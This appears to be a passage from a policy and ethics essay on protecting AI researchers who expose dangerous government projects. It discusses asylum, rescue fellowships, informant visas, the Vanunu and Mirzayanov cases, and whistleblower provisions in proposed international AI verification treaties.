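A government can give asylum to anyone, even someone who doesn't meet the Convention's definition, but a later government can withdraw it, as Gilbert warned in 2013. Ecuador had sheltered Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in its London embassy since 2012. In 2019 a new president withdrew his asylum, and British police carried him out.

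### Rescue fellowships

A researcher who is granted asylum still needs somewhere to work. In 1933 British academics founded the Academic Assistance Council, with Ernest Rutherford as its president, to find work for colleagues whom the Nazis had dismissed. Its best-known modern counterpart is Scholars at Risk, a network of more than 600 universities and other institutions in 52 countries. In about 2025 it assisted more than 500 scholars and arranged 164 visiting positions, according to EURAXESS Bulgaria's *SAR Newsletter*. These positions have to serve scholars from every subject and region. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) analyses 382 attacks on universities and their members around the world.

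Other programs are similar in size. IIE's *Now In Its 24th Year, Scholar Rescue Fund Surpasses 2,000th Fellowship* implies an average of about 80 fellowships a year, and more than a third of the latest applications came from Sudan. The Humboldt Foundation's *Supporting, networking, securing the future* (2026) reports that more than 350 Ukrainian researchers have continued their work in Germany and elsewhere in Europe since the Russian invasion. European governments can evidently fund this many places when they support the cause.

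These programs suit a professor fleeing a war better than an engineer fleeing a weapons project. Many AI researchers work for companies and have no academic record to show a university. A host may also hesitate to employ someone whose government calls her a spy. The money also runs out soon. Harvard Scholars at Risk's *Fellowship*, for example, lasts at most a year. Science at Risk found in a survey of Ukrainian researchers that emergency relocation gets people to safety quickly but often leaves them moving from one temporary post to another. A fellowship can support a researcher through her first year abroad, but she may never be able to return home.

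### Visas for informants

Beri and Baker propose giving American S visas to foreigners who report wrongdoing in AI, such as the smuggling of restricted chips. Congress created this visa in 1994 for witnesses and informants. The government can issue up to 250 a year, and close relatives can come too. But a law enforcement agency has to request the visa for the researcher, and her information must concern a criminal organisation or terrorism. That could cover smuggling but not a foreign government's lawful but reckless AI program.

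The CIA can also help bring in up to 100 people a year, including their families, under a 1949 law, when officials decide that admitting them serves national security. In 2025 it released videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to make contact. A researcher with valuable secrets may well get help this way, but as an intelligence source, not a whistleblower. One who wants to warn the world without strengthening the Pentagon has much less to offer the agency. A visa for AI whistleblowers would serve such a researcher better if an independent panel judged whether the danger was serious and the law let her keep technical methods to herself.

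### Vanunu and Mirzayanov

*The Sunday Times* supported Mordechai Vanunu in London but did not protect him from Israeli agents. The paper spent weeks checking his account with nuclear experts, which made the story credible but gave the agents time to find him. He grew restless, and a woman working for Israeli intelligence persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. The agents seized him there on 30 September 1986, five days before the paper published his story.

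Vanunu had prominent supporters during his 18 years in prison, including Joseph Rotblat, but Israel's allies put little pressure on its government. When he was released in 2004, Norwegian immigration officials were ready to give him asylum. Their government turned him down, partly because he had applied from outside Norway. Norway agreed in 2017 to admit him as the husband of a Norwegian, but Israel still would not let him leave.

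Vil Mirzayanov had worked for 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, and his job was to stop foreign spies from detecting traces of its work. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in *Moscow News* that the institute had produced a new kind of nerve agent, now known as Novichok, while Russia was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. They did not publish the formulas. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October and held him for 11 days. He spent about a month more in jail in 1994 after refusing to take part in a closed trial.

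The American ambassador criticised the prosecution, and Russian and Western scientists campaigned for Mirzayanov. Prosecutors had relied on unpublished secrecy rules, some written after his arrest, although Russia's new constitution forbade courts to apply such rules. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States.

Mirzayanov was lucky in his timing. Russia had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and wanted Western aid, so its government had reason to care what foreigners thought. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, and its allies preferred not to discuss them. Russian scientists protested again in 2023 for their colleagues in Novosibirsk, but two of the men still went to prison. Protest seems to work when the government needs something from the people protesting, but a researcher can't count on that when she decides to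 speak.

### Whistleblowing in an AI treaty

Governments could agree on protection in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programs as one way to check that countries obey limits on large AI projects. The country under inspection would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that foreign inspectors keep secure. The visits would be in person because a government can watch its researchers' computers. Every employee would stay for the same length of time, so that the length of a visit would not reveal who had spoken up.

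A researcher could read her employer's declarations on a screen hidden from both governments' officials, then say whether they match what she knows. The governments would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask, so she could report a hidden training run without handing over its code. She might receive asylum, and money if inspectors confirmed her report. Inspectors could also interview employees who did not want to report anything and look for contradictions.

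Large AI projects involve so many people that secrets are hard to keep. OpenAI credited 287 people outside Microsoft with contributing to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. If a government let only 20 people know, that chance would fall to 18%. If it also frightened them enough to cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would be 2%. Baker and colleagues concede that compartmentalized work and loyal staff might defeat a whistleblower program, and that automation could leave fewer people who know enough to report.

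A closed state can weaken private interviews, as happened in Iraq. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. By 7 March 2003, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Nobody had been interviewed abroad when the invasion began two weeks later. Iraq turned out to have no active program to build weapons of mass destruction, so the scientists' reluctance was poor evidence that they were hiding one.

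Because Iraqi scientists could choose whether to meet the inspectors, accepting could make them look disloyal. Making the meetings compulsory for everyone would remove that problem, but the scientists' relatives would still be under the government's control. The spouses and children of some Chinese AI researchers already need approval to travel, so an offer of asylum might force a researcher to choose between her own safety and her family. A treaty could require governments to let these families travel freely, starting before any inspection. A government that planned to cheat would probably reject such a clause, which would warn the other governments before they signed.

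Rewards can also attract liars. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told its intelligence service about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States cited his claims in its case for war, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made them up. Inspectors can delay a payment until they have confirmed a report, but a frightened researcher may need asylum the same day. Payment could also hurt an honest researcher. Gilbert notes that some judges consider whether the accused gained financially when deciding whether espionage is a political offence, which can block extradition. Moving the researcher somewhere safe at once, and deciding later on money and permanent residence, would reduce both problems.

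### Sharing responsibility for silence

Protection can change what a researcher has a duty to do. The engineer with the faulty targeting system had no duty to expose the fault because prison would be as bad for her as losing six years of healthy life, and the most she could be required to lose was four. If another country gave her and her family a secure home, and this reduced her loss to three years, she would have a duty to expose it. A government that could easily offer this protection but doesn't is partly responsible for her silence, which harms civilians.

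A government that threatens a researcher bears far more responsibility than a foreign government that turns her away, because it has silenced her itself. The foreign government only allows the harm, so on Barry and Øverland's view it is required to bear a much smaller burden to prevent it. But issuing a few dozen visas is a very small burden for a rich country. Such a country has a further reason to issue them if the weapon threatens its own citizens, since it would be asking her to take a risk on their behalf, much as York's village asks its night guard to. Universities and AI companies can share the responsibility for protecting her by offering permanent jobs.

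Governments can object that sheltering another country's leakers damages relations and encourages that country to shelter theirs. This objection carried some weight in Vanunu's case, because his secrets had been public for 18 years and asylum would have protected only him. But other technicians could see how little help he received. Researchers deciding whether to speak can judge an offer of protection only by how governments treated earlier whistleblowers, so refusing to protect one may also deter others from speaking.

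Sharing responsibility does not reduce the researcher's own duty when she could act without much sacrifice. An engineer who could decline a transfer to a weapons team without much risk cannot blame Norway for her decision to accept it. If she were offered protection that included her children, she would also lose her best excuse for keeping quiet.
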